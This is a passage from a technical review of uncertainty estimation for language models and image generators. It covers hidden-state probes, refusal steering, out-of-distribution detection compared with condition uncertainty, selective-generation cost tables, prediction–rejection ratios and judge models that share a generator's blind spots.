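A probe can be trained without first finding a meaningful feature. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on generic trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its hidden state after the question but before the answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, where they predicted correctness better than the confidence the models expressed in words. Their success on these other sets makes it less likely that the probes had only learned the peculiarities of one dataset.

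Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, argue that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall rather than whether an answer is true. The Karpathy example fits this view, because a strong association between a researcher and a paper may look like recall even if the association is wrong.

A fair test of a probe also has to control for information that is easy to read from the prompt, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) examines 444 programming tasks, where prompt length alone helps predict whether the code will pass its tests. The paper therefore fits a straight line from prompt length to each number in the hidden state, then subtracts the line's prediction from that number. The same correction would be useful for image prompts, since length may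 have influenced the results of both PUNC and EMoE.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes with predictors that use only the prompt's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these predictors, which is within the noise. The lead was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and 16.3 points on the same task for Gemma 2 2B.

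A probe that predicts refusals may not be measuring ignorance. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. Qwen answered many obscure older questions incorrectly but refused none of them. The date seems to have triggered the refusals more than a lack of knowledge did.

Kazei then steered the model once, just before the first word, along the direction that predicted refusals. The table shows results for 30 questions of each type, with the size of the change given relative to the average length of the hidden state.

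| Original response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards refusal | 97% opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals in the end |
| Refusal | 1.2 away from refusal | 77% became wrong answers |
| Right answer | 1.2 away from refusal | 93% stayed right |

Forcing the model to begin with the usual opening of a refusal, without editing the hidden state, also turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals. The direction therefore controls how the response begins. Steering away from refusal didn't give the model facts it lacked, and steering towards it often produced a cautious opening that the model could still follow with a wrong answer.

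Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger signal for correctness than two Qwen3 models. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, its probe beat the best prompt-based predictor by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly. This might explain the difference, but comparing a few models can't establish that. A probe that works well on one model may be of little use on another of similar size.

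### Reading an image generator before it draws

These experiments all concern language models, so their AUROCs are no evidence about image prompts. Phillips and colleagues expect self-distillation to work for other complex outputs, but the only diffusion models they mention are ones that generate text, which they leave to future work. For an image generator, one could sample several images per training prompt, convert them into CLIP vectors, and train a student to predict the distribution of those vectors from the text encoder's vectors for the prompt.

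The text encoder is a less promising source of signals than a language model's hidden state. Many developers take the encoder from another model and leave it unchanged while they train the denoising network. The encoder may therefore have encountered Kishida Fumio's name many times even if the denoising network never trained on his picture. A feature for familiar names in the encoder would then miss the denoising network's knowledge gap. It could still help with problems that start in the encoder, such as unfamiliar languages or two names with nearly identical vectors. EMoE takes its signal from inside the denoising network, and its score is ready halfway through the first step.

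Another possible signal comes from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \lambda\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

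The gap in brackets is available at the first step, before any recognisable image exists. A small gap means the prompt barely changes the prediction, possibly because the model has not learned what the words refer to.

The gap has another meaning as well, which follows from how the noise is added. If $z_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean compressed image, then for an ideal network

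$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) = \frac{a_t}{\sigma_t}\left(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid z_t] - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid z_t, c]\right)$$

At the first step, $z_t$ is almost pure noise, so the gap is roughly proportional to the difference between the average image for the prompt and the average of all images. The gap for "a snowy field" is large because its average image is white. Dogs appear in so many poses and places that their average image is a blur, probably similar to the average of all images. The gap for "a dog" can therefore be small even if the model draws dogs perfectly.

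A consistent mistake can also produce a large gap. If the model treats Jeff Einstein as Albert Einstein, the prompt strongly changes the prediction, but towards the wrong person. The gap measures how much the prompt influences the first step, which is only loosely related to whether the result will be right.

The ratings that Poesina and colleagues collected would allow a direct test of both signals. For each prompt, one could compute the gap in SDXL over several initial noises, train a probe on the text encoder's vectors, and compare both with people's ratings of the images. To be useful, either signal would have to predict the ratings better than the predictor Poesina and colleagues built, which used only the prompt's text.

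## How it differs from out-of-distribution detection

Researchers often test a measure of condition uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for unusual prompts than for ordinary ones. Franchi and colleagues compared descriptions of microscope images with descriptions of everyday photographs, and Berry and colleagues compared Finnish prompts with English ones. Both tests use unusual prompts as a stand-in for prompts the generator handles badly. This is reasonable but imperfect, because a generator can draw some unusual things well and some ordinary things badly.

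### Where a prompt came from and what the model can do with it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that did not come from the training distribution. For classifiers, this usually means inputs whose correct label was missing from training, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A picture of an airplane is OOD for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Some studies also count familiar objects that look different, such as cartoon cats, as OOD.

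Let $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ be the distribution of the training prompts and $p_{\text{new}}(c)$ that of the unusual ones. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best score for telling two such distributions apart is their ratio:

$$s(c) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(c)}{p_{\text{train}}(c)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other score detects more of the unusual inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

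The best measure of condition uncertainty is instead the expected unreliability of the output, $u^*(c) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c]$. The ratio $s(c)$ does not contain $r$, so it stays the same if a developer trains a better generator on the same data. The results of an OOD test depend on which unusual prompts a researcher picks, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes, but $u^*(c)$ does not, because it does not contain $p_{\text{new}}$.

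*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes that safety monitors for classifiers should detect inputs outside the model's scope, the set of inputs for which its output is right. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes. For a generator with random outputs, scope is a matter of degree, which $u^*(c)$ measures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as in scope if it activates the internal features that the prediction relies on. An image can look normal and lead to a confident prediction without activating those features.

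### Unusual image, unusual prompt or unusual pair

A classifier has one input, but a text-to-image system involves both a prompt and an image. Either can be unusual, and so can their combination.

Testing whether an image $x$ is unusual, as an X-ray would be for a generator trained on holiday photographs, requires an estimate of $p(x)$ or something similar. The same test for a prompt $c$ requires an estimate of $p(c)$. A text-to-image model learns $p(x \mid c)$, which does not include how common each prompt is, so testing the prompt also requires a separate model of text or a sample of the training prompts.

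A pair can be unusual even if both parts are ordinary, as when a photograph of a horse has the caption "a camel". The joint probability $p(x, c) = p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$ is low for such a mismatch, but it is also low for any rare prompt. Dividing by $p(x)$ and $p(c)$ removes this effect:

$$\frac{p(x, c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

The right side measures how much more probable the prompt makes the image. It is low for the horse captioned as a camel and high for a correct picture of a horse on the moon, even though that picture and its caption are both rare.

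Most OOD detectors for images test only the image. PUNC compares a caption of the image with the prompt, which is closest to testing the image and prompt as a pair. Testing the pair is also most relevant to whether the generator did what the user asked.

### How image detectors work, and how likelihood misleads

The most obvious way to detect unusual images is to train a generative model on familiar ones and flag any image with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers.

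A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed an average of 3.464 bits per colour value for photographs from that dataset, but only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would therefore reject the familiar photographs and accept the house numbers. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

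For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference using the means and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the model. A one-dimensional example shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose the familiar values have mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a bell curve that fits them perfectly. Its log-likelihood is a constant minus $x^2/8$. The average penalty is 0.5 for familiar values but only 0.125 for unfamiliar values with the same mean and variance 1. The unfamiliar values are more likely on average because they cluster where the density is highest. If the model is instead trained on the narrower set, the wider set gets a lower likelihood, which matches the asymmetry in the experiment.

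A model can also assign high density to an image that it rarely produces. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, and treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) instead uses an estimate of each image's complexity to correct for the high likelihoods of simple images. Both methods detect many of the cases where plain likelihood fails.

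Diffusion models have the same weakness. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and used its approximate likelihood to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.091, far worse than guessing. They then followed each image along its path to pure noise, measured how sharply the path curves, and flagged images whose values were unusual for CIFAR-10. This raised the AUROC to 0.965.

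The diffusion model in that second test was trained on ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10 or house numbers. It only supplied measurements, and the program's record of CIFAR-10 determined what counted as familiar. A detector can therefore be excellent even if we can't learn anything from it about what the underlying model can generate.

The other main approach is reconstruction, the repair test used by DDPM-OOD and LMD. Older versions used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and restore it. *SCOPED* (2025) notes that their results are sensitive to the design of the compressed layer. The network may restore even unfamiliar images well if this layer is too large, and may fail to restore familiar ones if it is too small.

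Likelihood and reconstruction both need a test image, which a prompt alone doesn't provide.

### Four kinds of prompt

The table shows when a prompt counts as OOD and what a good measure of condition uncertainty should be for it.

| Prompt | Example | OOD? | Condition uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and served well | "A dog in a garden" | No | Low |
| Familiar, but ambiguous or too hard | "A photo of a bat", or "eleven apples on a table" for a generator that miscounts | No | High |
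| New combination of known concepts, served well | "A zebra playing chess on a glacier" | Yes | Low |
| Unknown concept, served badly | A portrait of a politician absent from the training data | Yes | High |

OOD detection and condition uncertainty agree on the dog and the politician but disagree on the bat, the apples and the zebra. Even a perfect OOD detector would fail to flag the miscounted apples and would wrongly flag the zebra. A test that contains only prompts like the dog and the politician therefore can't show whether a score measures the model's ignorance or only the prompt's novelty.

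Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is high even though the photographs are familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this uncertainty could separate such photographs from pictures of unknown classes, and got an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, give an example of the opposite kind. They tested an English-to-French translation model on legal texts from a source outside its training data. The translations were among the model's best. The detectors also failed to recognise these texts as OOD, with AUROCs between 0.389 and 0.511 for the three that used only the English text. One likely reason is that nearly half of the distinct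 words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data. Although the detectors failed at OOD detection, their scores would have been useful to someone deciding whether to trust the translations.

### A classifier that never consults the generator

Simple text methods can also separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones with a high AUROC, which makes the same result less impressive for an uncertainty method. The main tests of PUNC and EMoE did not compare them with a simple text method. Franchi and colleagues compared PUNC with methods that compare images, and Berry and colleagues compared EMoE with DECU and router entropy.

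Two obvious alternatives are a classifier trained on the text of the prompts and the distance between a prompt's embedding and that of the nearest ordinary prompt. Either might separate the sets without any information about the generator. One of the published microscopy prompts begins "This is a microscopic image", so searching for a single word might be enough for that set.

Ren and colleagues tried something similar with a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged the vectors that the model's encoder computed for each article and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to distinguish the training articles from general web text. The classifier distinguished new BBC articles from five other collections, including CNN articles and online chats, with AUROCs of 0.959 to 1.000. It used the model's encoder, so it wasn't completely independent of the model,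 but it didn't need any summaries.

People also rated the summaries, so the next table can compare how well two scores detect unusual articles with how well they predict bad summaries. The first score measures how far an article is from the BBC training articles, relative to its distance from general web text. The second, perplexity, is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own summary.

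| Score | Separating CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles (AUROC) | Ranking BBC summaries by quality (Kendall's correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the article | 0.828 | 0.015 |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.256 |

Distance was good at detecting articles from another publisher but nearly useless for predicting which BBC articles would get a bad summary. Perplexity was somewhat useful for predicting summary quality, even though it was worse than guessing at detecting the other publisher's articles. Someone who chose between the two scores by how well they detected OOD articles would therefore have picked the wrong one for predicting summary quality.

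When Ren and colleagues mixed BBC articles with other collections, the correlation between distance and summary quality rose from 0.015 to 0.336. It rose because the summaries were worse for some of the other collections, and distance distinguished those collections from the rest. Distance did not predict summary quality for individual BBC articles any better than before.

The same could happen with image prompts. Suppose a generator fails on 10 of 100 ordinary prompts and 80 of 100 unusual ones. A score based only on which set a prompt came from would predict failures with an AUROC of 0.85 across all 200 prompts, but only 0.5 within either set. If unusual prompts also fail more often, checking a score against real failures is therefore not enough to show that it does more than detect unusual prompts.

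### Holding novelty fixed

A better test would compare prompts that are equally unusual but differ in whether the generator succeeds. If $n(c)$ measures how unusual a prompt is, for instance by its distance from ordinary prompts, the quantity of interest is

$$P\left(U(c_1) > U(c_2) \mid c_1 \text{ fails},\ c_2 \text{ succeeds},\ n(c_1) = n(c_2)\right)$$

This is an AUROC computed only from pairs with the same novelty. To measure it, researchers would write prompts in one style and at one length, generate several images for each, and have people judge the images. They would also need to compare familiar and unusual prompts that the generator handles equally well. A measure of ignorance should differ little between these two groups.

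EMoE's results within a single language come closest to this. They were encouraging for Finnish prompts containing "pizza" but weak for English captions.

A side experiment by Franchi and colleagues could provide better material. They used four generators to make pictures of seven political leaders, then used Molmo, their captioning model, to check whether the right person appeared. In real photographs, Molmo had recognised Emmanuel Macron every time and Giorgia Meloni 73% of the time. In the generated images, it recognised Macron 94% to 98% of the time but Meloni only 15% to 28%. Imperfect recognition can't explain such a large gap, so all four generators probably drew her badly.

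Two of the leaders would make an especially good test because the generators differ:

| Generator | Justin Trudeau recognised | King Charles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 36% | 76% |
| SDXS | 80% | 40% |

A good uncertainty score should be higher for Trudeau than for King Charles with PixArt-Σ, and higher for King Charles than for Trudeau with SDXS. A score based only on the text can't do both, because the prompts are the same for both generators. Franchi and colleagues reported only whether Molmo recognised each person, so it is unknown whether any of the uncertainty scores would do both.

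The experiment also shows that it is hard to establish that a model doesn't know a concept. Molmo recognised Kishida Fumio in only 33% of real photographs but in 62% to 88% of the generated ones. Either the generators exaggerate the features Molmo relies on, or Molmo misidentified many portraits of other people as him. People who know what Kishida looks like would be better judges.

### The criticism of OOD detection and the replies

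Li and colleagues argue that the usual OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, even for classifiers, because a classifier learns only what is necessary to distinguish its training classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, which are OOD. Training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537.

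They raise a similar objection to likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. Likelihood gives only the denominator, so a better generative model can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar values has an AUROC of about 0.855, because it also flags values like −3, which are rare in both groups. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would treat larger values as more likely to be OOD and reach about 0.921, the best possible AUROC.

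Their argument about epistemic uncertainty is the most relevant to prompts. They reason that with unlimited training data, a model's parameters are known exactly and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with a single trainable layer, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But the argument assumes that the training data determine all of the parameters, which isn't true in Young's example with two types of question. A large image generator could likewise remain uncertain about a politician who never appears in its training data.

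*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces part of the poor performance to faulty tests. In one widely used benchmark, the OOD set included a class the model had been trained on, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to the conceptual criticism, since a clean benchmark doesn't give a detector information it never learned. *SCOPED* allows a broad collection of other images alongside the familiar ones, which gives the detector a rough substitute for the missing half of the ratio but will work best if the OOD inputs resemble that collection.

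Li and colleagues criticise using uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. The same mismatch affects the use of OOD inputs to evaluate uncertainty, and Paplhám and colleagues measured how large it can be. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each detected OOD images and by how well each identified a classifier's regret. Regret is how much worse the classifier does on an input than the best possible classifier would. They estimated regret on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per image.

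The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the OOD images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. Chance probably doesn't explain these low correlations, because the regret ranking was nearly the same when the networks were retrained (0.93). The two rankings agreed more when the task was estimating people's ages from photographs, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. OOD detection can therefore be a fair proxy for some tasks and almost useless for others. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for image generators, so it is unclear which case PUNC and EMoE resemble.

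### When the training data are secret

There is still a good case for connecting the two problems. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, calls an input from a distribution the model has never seen "the prototypical case of ignorance". In its ImageNet tests, ensembles clearly beat a single model at OOD detection but had no clear advantage at deciding which predictions to reject, so part of what they add seems to be information about what the training data cover.

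The survey also mentions a broader definition, under which an input is OOD if the model can't generalise to it or its designers don't want it to. The zebra playing chess is not OOD by that definition, and much of the disagreement disappears. But benchmarks usually label inputs by their source, because that requires no judgement about each output.

The strongest practical argument for using the model's own uncertainty is that users of a commercial generator rarely have access to its training data. Without a sample of those data, they can't compute how far a prompt is from them or train a classifier like the one Ren and colleagues used. Berry and colleagues designed EMoE for this situation. Apart from the images themselves, the model's uncertainty may then be the only evidence of how well the training data cover a prompt. EMoE's average uncertainties for 25 languages are a good example of this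 use.

Such evidence is most useful for deciding what to check. If a score is high for a whole language or subject, a developer can generate a few dozen images and have people check them, since the model may handle the prompts well even if they are unusual. Low scores also need checking, at least for important subjects, because every version of the model may draw the same wrong person.

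## Using the scores to flag unreliable outputs

An uncertainty score is useful when a system responds differently to high and low values. *HARMONY* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about images, describes the simplest rule, in which the system answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Developers set the threshold at the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a calibration set, a collection of examples with known outcomes.

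The size of a score means little without known outcomes to compare it with. A PUNC score of 0.4, for example, doesn't mean a 40% chance of a bad image. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) describes the lack of calibrated uncertainty estimates as a critical limitation of generative models.

### Generate, ask, look up or decline

Suppose a developer has managed to convert a score into a probability of failure. The best response then depends on costs. Let $L$ be the cost of a bad output, $k_a$ the cost of taking action $a$, and $u_a(c)$ the probability of a bad output after taking it. The best action has the lowest expected cost:

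$$k_a + L\,u_a(c)$$

In the table, the penalty is 10 for a bad output, 1 for asking the user a question, 2 for looking something up, and 4 for declining. For an image generator, looking something up could mean finding a photograph and adding it to the prompt. The photo of a bat and the portrait of the politician each fail half the time without help. A helpful action lowers the failure rate to 5%, and an unhelpful one leaves it unchanged. All these values are invented.

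| Prompt | Generate | Ask | Look up | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a bat" (ambiguity) | 5 | **1.5** | 7 | 4 |
| A portrait of an unfamiliar politician (knowledge gap) | 5 | 6 | **2.5** | 4 |
| "Name a desert animal" (output variability) | **0.5** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

A perfect estimate of the failure probability would be the same for the bat and the politician, so the system couldn't use it to decide whether to ask the user or look something up. The system also needs to estimate how much each action would help, which depends on the source of the uncertainty. If no photograph of the politician is available, declining becomes the best option.

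Another option is to discard the image and try again. This helps if the generator usually succeeds, such as when it draws a camel correctly nine times in ten, but it wastes computation if every attempt shows the wrong person. A score for the finished image, like the one from Jazbec and colleagues, suits this decision better than a score for the prompt.

### Measuring a ranking without a threshold

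The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which Goloburda and colleagues use, shows how well a score works across many thresholds. A program rejects the most uncertain outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest. Plotting this quality against the share rejected gives a curve, and $A$ is the area under it:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

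The oracle always rejects the worst outputs first, so a PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking. A PRR of 0 means the ranking is no better than random rejection, and a negative value means it is worse. Goloburda and colleagues stop at 75% rejection because a system that rejected everything would be useless.

Suppose there are two right and two wrong answers, and rejecting them by score removes a wrong one, then a right one, then the other wrong one. The accuracy of the remaining answers starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.67, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.67. With the oracle, it is 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.79, and with random rejection it stays at 0.5. With these averages as the areas, the PRR is (0.67 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5), or 0.57 before rounding the averages.

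Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of prompts instead. If $C$ pairs have the same order on both measures and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The ideal value for uncertainty and accuracy is −1. Mei and colleagues chose this measure for S-QUBED because a video's accuracy is a matter of degree, whereas the usual calibration errors require answers that are either right or wrong. At a value of −0.12, the more uncertain prompt has the less accurate output in 56% of pairs and the more accurate output in 44%.

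Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would change neither. A good result therefore shows that a useful threshold may exist but does not give its value.

### Three versions of each question

Goloburda and colleagues published the most direct test of how the source of uncertainty affects these scores in April 2026. They built 539 triplets of factual questions, 1,617 questions in all, starting from questions with several right answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, and graduate students checked and corrected the results:

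- One version has a single right answer, so a wrong answer indicates a knowledge gap.
- Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- An ambiguous version lacks a necessary detail. In an example from the instructions, a question that names three football tournaments becomes one about "those tournaments".

They tested 16 uncertainty methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, none of them current. Some methods use token probabilities, some check whether sampled answers agree, some combine the two, and one asks the model to state its confidence. GPT-5 judged the answers. For an ambiguous question, an answer counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or refused to answer.

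The table shows the average PRR of several methods across the five models. The ambiguity column includes both ambiguous and single-answer questions.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous questions mixed in | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
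| Entropy over wordings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. It was the best of the 16 methods on questions with one right answer, but its PRR fell by more than a third in each of the other settings. With all three types together, the much simpler entropy over wordings scored slightly higher than every other method. All 16 methods had a lower average whenever variety or ambiguity was present.

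### Too high for variety, too low for ambiguity

When several answers are right, the scores tend to be too high. If a model splits its probability equally among $N$ right answers, a score based on the negative logarithm of an answer's probability equals $\log N$. For a prompt that asks for a desert animal, eight equally likely right answers give a score of 3 bits, the same as eight equally likely wrong ones. Methods that compare sampled answers have the same problem, because they count "camel" and "scorpion" as disagreement even though both are right.

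Uncertainty scores tend to be too low when the question is ambiguous. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so the answers had high probabilities and agreed with each other. As a result, ambiguous questions often had lower scores than clear questions that the models got wrong.

No single threshold can correct both errors, because lowering it to catch more ambiguous questions also flags more questions with many good answers, and raising it to flag fewer of those misses more ambiguous questions. A system could instead use a separate test for ambiguity, such as the clarification method of Hou and colleagues, to decide when to ask the user what they meant, and use the general score to decide when to decline to answer.

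The evidence for the two failures isn't equally strong. Mixing in ambiguous questions lowered the PRR of semantic entropy for all five models, by 0.065 to 0.265. Allowing several right answers lowered it by 0.506 for Llama 70B, 0.202 for GPT-4.1, 0.121 for Gemma and 0.003 for Qwen, but raised it by 0.029 for Llama 8B. Llama 70B and GPT-4.1 therefore account for almost 90% of the average fall.

These were also the two most accurate models. A model that has learned many right answers will have more harmless variety, which may explain why its scores degrade most. But GPT-4.1 got only 44 of the open questions wrong, so its PRR depends on few errors.

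Part of the fall with ambiguous questions could come from the change in the mixture of questions. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 5% of single-answer questions. It never asked for clarification, so all 539 ambiguous questions counted as errors, and the error rate of the mixture was about 53%. Although the PRR adjusts for what random rejection and an oracle would achieve, detecting a few wrong answers is a different task from detecting a large group of ambiguous questions.

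Gemma and Llama 70B never asked for clarification either, and Llama 8B asked most often, for 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Goloburda and colleagues describe these as responses without special instructions, but their prompt told the models to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages asking a question. The near-zero rates are therefore poor evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary conversation.

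The experiment covers only short factual answers. Image prompts usually have far more than eight acceptable outputs, so variety probably inflates scores based on the spread of images even more.

### When unfamiliar prompts are rare

How many flags are correct also depends on how common difficult prompts are. PUNC with ROUGE-L had an average FPR95 of 40.78% on microscopy prompts. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 5% of them about unfamiliar subjects, and PUNC separates these from ordinary prompts as well as it did the microscopy prompts.

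The FPR95 of 40.78% has two possible meanings here. If unfamiliar prompts are the positive class, a threshold that flags 95% of them also flags 40.78% of ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts 40.78% of unfamiliar prompts.

| Positive class | Unfamiliar prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
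| Unfamiliar | 475 of 500 | 3,874 of 9,500 | 11% |
| Ordinary | 296 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 38% |

Franchi and colleagues don't appear to state which meaning they use, but their results provide some evidence. If the 2,000 vague prompts are the negative class, every false positive rate must be a multiple of 0.05%. All 16 nonzero rates for PUNC on these prompts are, including 82.85% and 83.10%, but rates for the older methods, such as 96.56% and 88.32%, are not.

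For PUNC, the ordinary prompts therefore seem to be the positive class, as the AUPR evidence also suggests. If the microscopy results follow the same convention, the answer is about 38%. The answer also depends on the generator. It would be about 47% with PixArt-Σ, which had an FPR95 of 16.85%, and 32% with SDXS, which had an FPR95 of 55.28%.

In the original test, a third of the prompts were about microscopy, and about 86% of the flags at the same threshold would have been correct. If only 1% of a service's prompts were unfamiliar, the share of correct flags would fall to 11%. To estimate this share, a developer needs to know how often users submit unfamiliar prompts, which AUROC and FPR95 don't measure.

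These calculations count a flag as correct if the prompt is unfamiliar, though the image may still be fine. A flag that is correct 38% of the time could be good enough for showing a small warning or choosing which images people should check. It would be a bad reason to decline a prompt, because the service would reject 475 ordinary prompts along with 296 unfamiliar ones.

### What each score costs

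The scores differ enormously in how much computation they need for a new prompt.

| Method | Computation for one prompt |
|---|---|
| MetaUE | One pass through a text encoder and a small network |
| EMoE | Half of one denoising step on four paths |
| PUNC | One image and one caption |
| 2XDM | Two images |
| DDPM-OOD | About 50 times as many network passes as one image |
| S-QUBED | 100 videos |

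The table leaves out the preparation each method needs. MetaUE, which has been tested only on language models, must first be trained on many scored answers, whereas EMoE and PUNC use existing models. The figure for DDPM-OOD assumes the settings from its original paper and amounts to about 1,000 passes for a generator that takes 20 steps per image.

If the user is going to get an image anyway, PUNC adds only the caption, and 2XDM adds one more image. Unlike EMoE's score, both scores are available only after the first image has been generated, so they can't save the computation used to make it.

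S-QUBED is practical for studying a model but hardly practical for warning users about unreliable outputs. Mei and colleagues considered testing it on Google's Veo 3, but at the time they could generate only 5 to 20 videos a month, so scoring one prompt would have taken at least five months. A developer could reduce the average compute per prompt by running a faster scoring method on every prompt and a slower one only on the prompts that the first flags, but the slower method would then never be run on the mistakes that the faster one misses.

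### Judges with the same blind spots

Testing any of these scores requires knowing which outputs are bad. Without reference samples, researchers often use another model to judge the outputs, and that model may share the generator's errors. For example, the Stable Diffusion 1 models in EMoE use a text encoder from CLIP, and the CLIP score relies on an encoder from the same family. If these encoders give Jeff Einstein and Albert Einstein nearly the same vector, the generator may draw Albert when asked for Jeff, and the image may still get a high CLIP score.

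An uncertainty score can look better than it is when it and the judge used to evaluate it miss the same failures. Suppose a generator fails on 20 of 100 prompts. On ten of them, the images vary and look wrong, and both the score and the judge detect the problem. On the other ten, the generator consistently draws a more famous person instead, and neither detects it. Measured against the judge, the score would appear to catch every failure, although it caught only ten of the 20.

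A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the generator's adds noise to the labels, which usually makes a good score look worse rather than better. The main concern is therefore whether the judge fails on the same prompts as the generator, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

In the triplet study, GPT-5 judged the model's answers to the clear questions by comparing them with the right answers, which it was given. Goloburda and colleagues had a person label 50 answers per model and question type, and GPT-5 agreed with that person in 98.0% to 100% of cases. A judge that must recognise a politician in an image without a reference photo has a harder task and is unlikely to be as reliable.

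### A checker that can abstain

One way to limit the damage is to let the judge leave a case undecided. *SpatialBench-UC* (Rostane, 2026) does this for prompts such as "A photo of a cat to the left of a chair." Its 200 prompts combine 50 object pairs with four spatial relations. Three systems each generated four images per prompt.

The checker uses an object detector to draw a box around each object. For left and right, it compares the horizontal centres of the boxes, $x_A$ and $x_B$, relative to the image width $W$:

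$$d = \frac{x_A - x_B}{W}$$

With a margin of 0.1, the image passes "A left of B" if $d$ is below −0.1 and fails if $d$ is above 0.1. The checker abstains if $d$ is in between, if it can't find an object, if several objects match one name, or if side-by-side boxes overlap too much.

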